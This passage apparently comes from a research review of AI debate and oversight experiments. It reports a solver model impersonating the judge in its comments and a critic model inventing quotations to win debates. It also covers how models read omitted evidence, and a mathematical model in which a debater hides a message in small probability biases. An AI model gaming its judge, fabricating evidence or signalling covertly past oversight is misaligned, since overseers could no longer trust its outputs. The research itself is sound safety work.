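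Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with Bob and 72.6 percent without him. Rewarding her instead for answers that matched the known solutions raised the peak to 77.3 percent, so adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap. Debate helped more later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

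Bob also changed during training. Early on, he often conceded that Alice was right, as one version of his instructions told him to do, and his agreement was informative. But he received more reward when the judge rejected her answer. By late in training, he rarely conceded and consistently aimed to get her answer rejected.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. In another test, they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. The judge could have checked his claims against the problem and her solution, but they often persuaded it anyway. When a judge doesn't check the evidence it is given, that evidence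 is in effect cheap talk.

When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the ordinary judge. The ordinary judge had gained nothing from her replies, just as the stronger judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gained nothing from further rounds. Replies seem to matter most when the judge accepts unfounded criticism.

Kenton and colleagues report that a similar study by Wells and colleagues found that exploitation of the judge got worse even as the solver became more accurate. They write that a key difference is that the model in that study could already solve most of its easier problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues also rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, but he improved only slowly. He could learn to recognise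 correct solutions, so his difficulty was convincing the judge.

### How models read omissions

The debate experiments measure whether judges reach the right verdict, but not what they conclude from missing evidence. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) measures this directly in a game between two language models. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chooses which facts to state and may lie, but each statement lowers its payoff. The receiver can check only half of the kinds of facts. It can make only a few checks, which lower its payoff, and then it estimates all the facts. Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 games with 12 facts and 90 with 24.

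Mahmud and colleagues calculate a receiver's "pessimism" by adding up how far its estimates of the facts the sender left out fall below those facts' prior averages, with more weight on important facts. A score of zero means that, on balance, the receiver treats silence as uninformative. In the 12-fact game, receivers treated silence as mildly bad news, with scores from 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.10 for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the 24-fact game, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini scored between −0.02 and 0, which means they treated silence as carrying little or no information.

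Senders left out far more in the large game. Weighted by importance to the sender, omitted facts averaged 59 percent of the total, compared with 28 percent in the small game. If receivers had marked down every omission by the same amount, their scores should have risen.

That does not prove the receivers were naive. When statements are costly, a sender may omit a fact because it isn't worth stating, and senders in this game also wanted receivers to estimate some facts accurately. The pessimism score does not show whether the omitted facts were worse than average.

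Mahmud and colleagues also had Grok 4.1 Fast play sender to GPT-5-mini in three versions of the game, with results that are harder to reconcile with disclosure theory. In the first, the sender could say anything without penalty and nobody could check it. The second used the ordinary rules. In the third, the receiver learned the true value of any fact the sender mentioned. Grok lied much less in this version and relied more on omission. A skeptical receiver should be most suspicious of silence here, because a sender with good news can prove it. But GPT-5-mini became less pessimistic about omitted facts as statements became more credible. It still made its most accurate estimates in the third version.

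Other AI judges have responded to missing evidence by declining to decide. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) removed the relevant evidence for 300 claims and left only items written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters gave a verdict on 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion gave a verdict on 21. Declining was right because the experimenters had removed the evidence regardless of what it showed. If an advocate for the claims had removed it, a judge who stayed undecided would have been taking the remaining evidence at face value.

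### True statements that serve another purpose

An advocate who cannot lie or hide anything relevant to the verdict may still be able to choose which accurate statements to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines this choice in a mathematical model, without testing language models. In the model, a debater has to win but also wants the transcript to reveal something about a second question that the judge never asked.

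The model uses a version of doubly-efficient debate for computations that involve chance. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next digit of the computation will be a 1, and a random draw with that probability then determines the digit. Bob can object, but the judge estimates the true probability from a limited sample, so it penalises only errors above a certain size.

Suppose the true probability is always 0.5 and errors of 0.01 are too small to penalise. Alice can state 0.51 at every step to convey "yes" on the hidden question and 0.49 to convey "no". One digit reveals almost nothing, but a reader who knew the code could count the 1s and guess the message correctly about 74 percent of the time after 1,000 steps and about 98 percent of the time after 10,000.

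The information conveyed generally grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the bias, until the whole message has been conveyed. Doubling the bias therefore has about the same effect as quadrupling the number of rounds. Alice can use small biases to pursue her second aim without affecting her chance of winning, but larger ones give Bob grounds for a successful objection.

The paper proposes a check for errors that persist over a series of rounds. The check reduces how much bias Alice can get away with, but it gives the judge more work, and the transcript may still convey other information.

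Advocates have the same freedom when they choose evidence. Suppose either of two accurate reports would prove that a patch is safe, but one also makes a competitor's product look unreliable. The advocate defending the patch can win by showing the report that hurts the competitor. An opponent who cares only about the verdict has no reason to supply the context that would clear the competitor.

### Strategic withholding by trained debaters

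It is hard to find direct tests of whether an AI judge does better when its instructions explain who selected the evidence, what other evidence that advocate probably has and how to interpret gaps. Instructions can change how a model plays the receiver. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok a summary of how often the best receivers checked each kind of statement, and it spent less on checking without becoming less accurate. But the summary covered only the statements a sender had made, not those it had left out.

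The second question is whether debaters learn to withhold evidence when training rewards them for winning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Bob learned to invent quotations, but the judge could already see the problem and Alice's solution, so Bob had no private evidence to hide. The senders in *Verification Required* had private information, but they were ordinary models that had not been trained in the game.

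An experiment based on the patch example would address both questions. Researchers could give an advocate a report that it can show or withhold but cannot alter, train the advocate to raise the judge's confidence, and record every report it hides. If the theory is right, the advocate should learn to hide every report below 0.5 from a face-value judge, but almost none from a judge who grows skeptical of silence.
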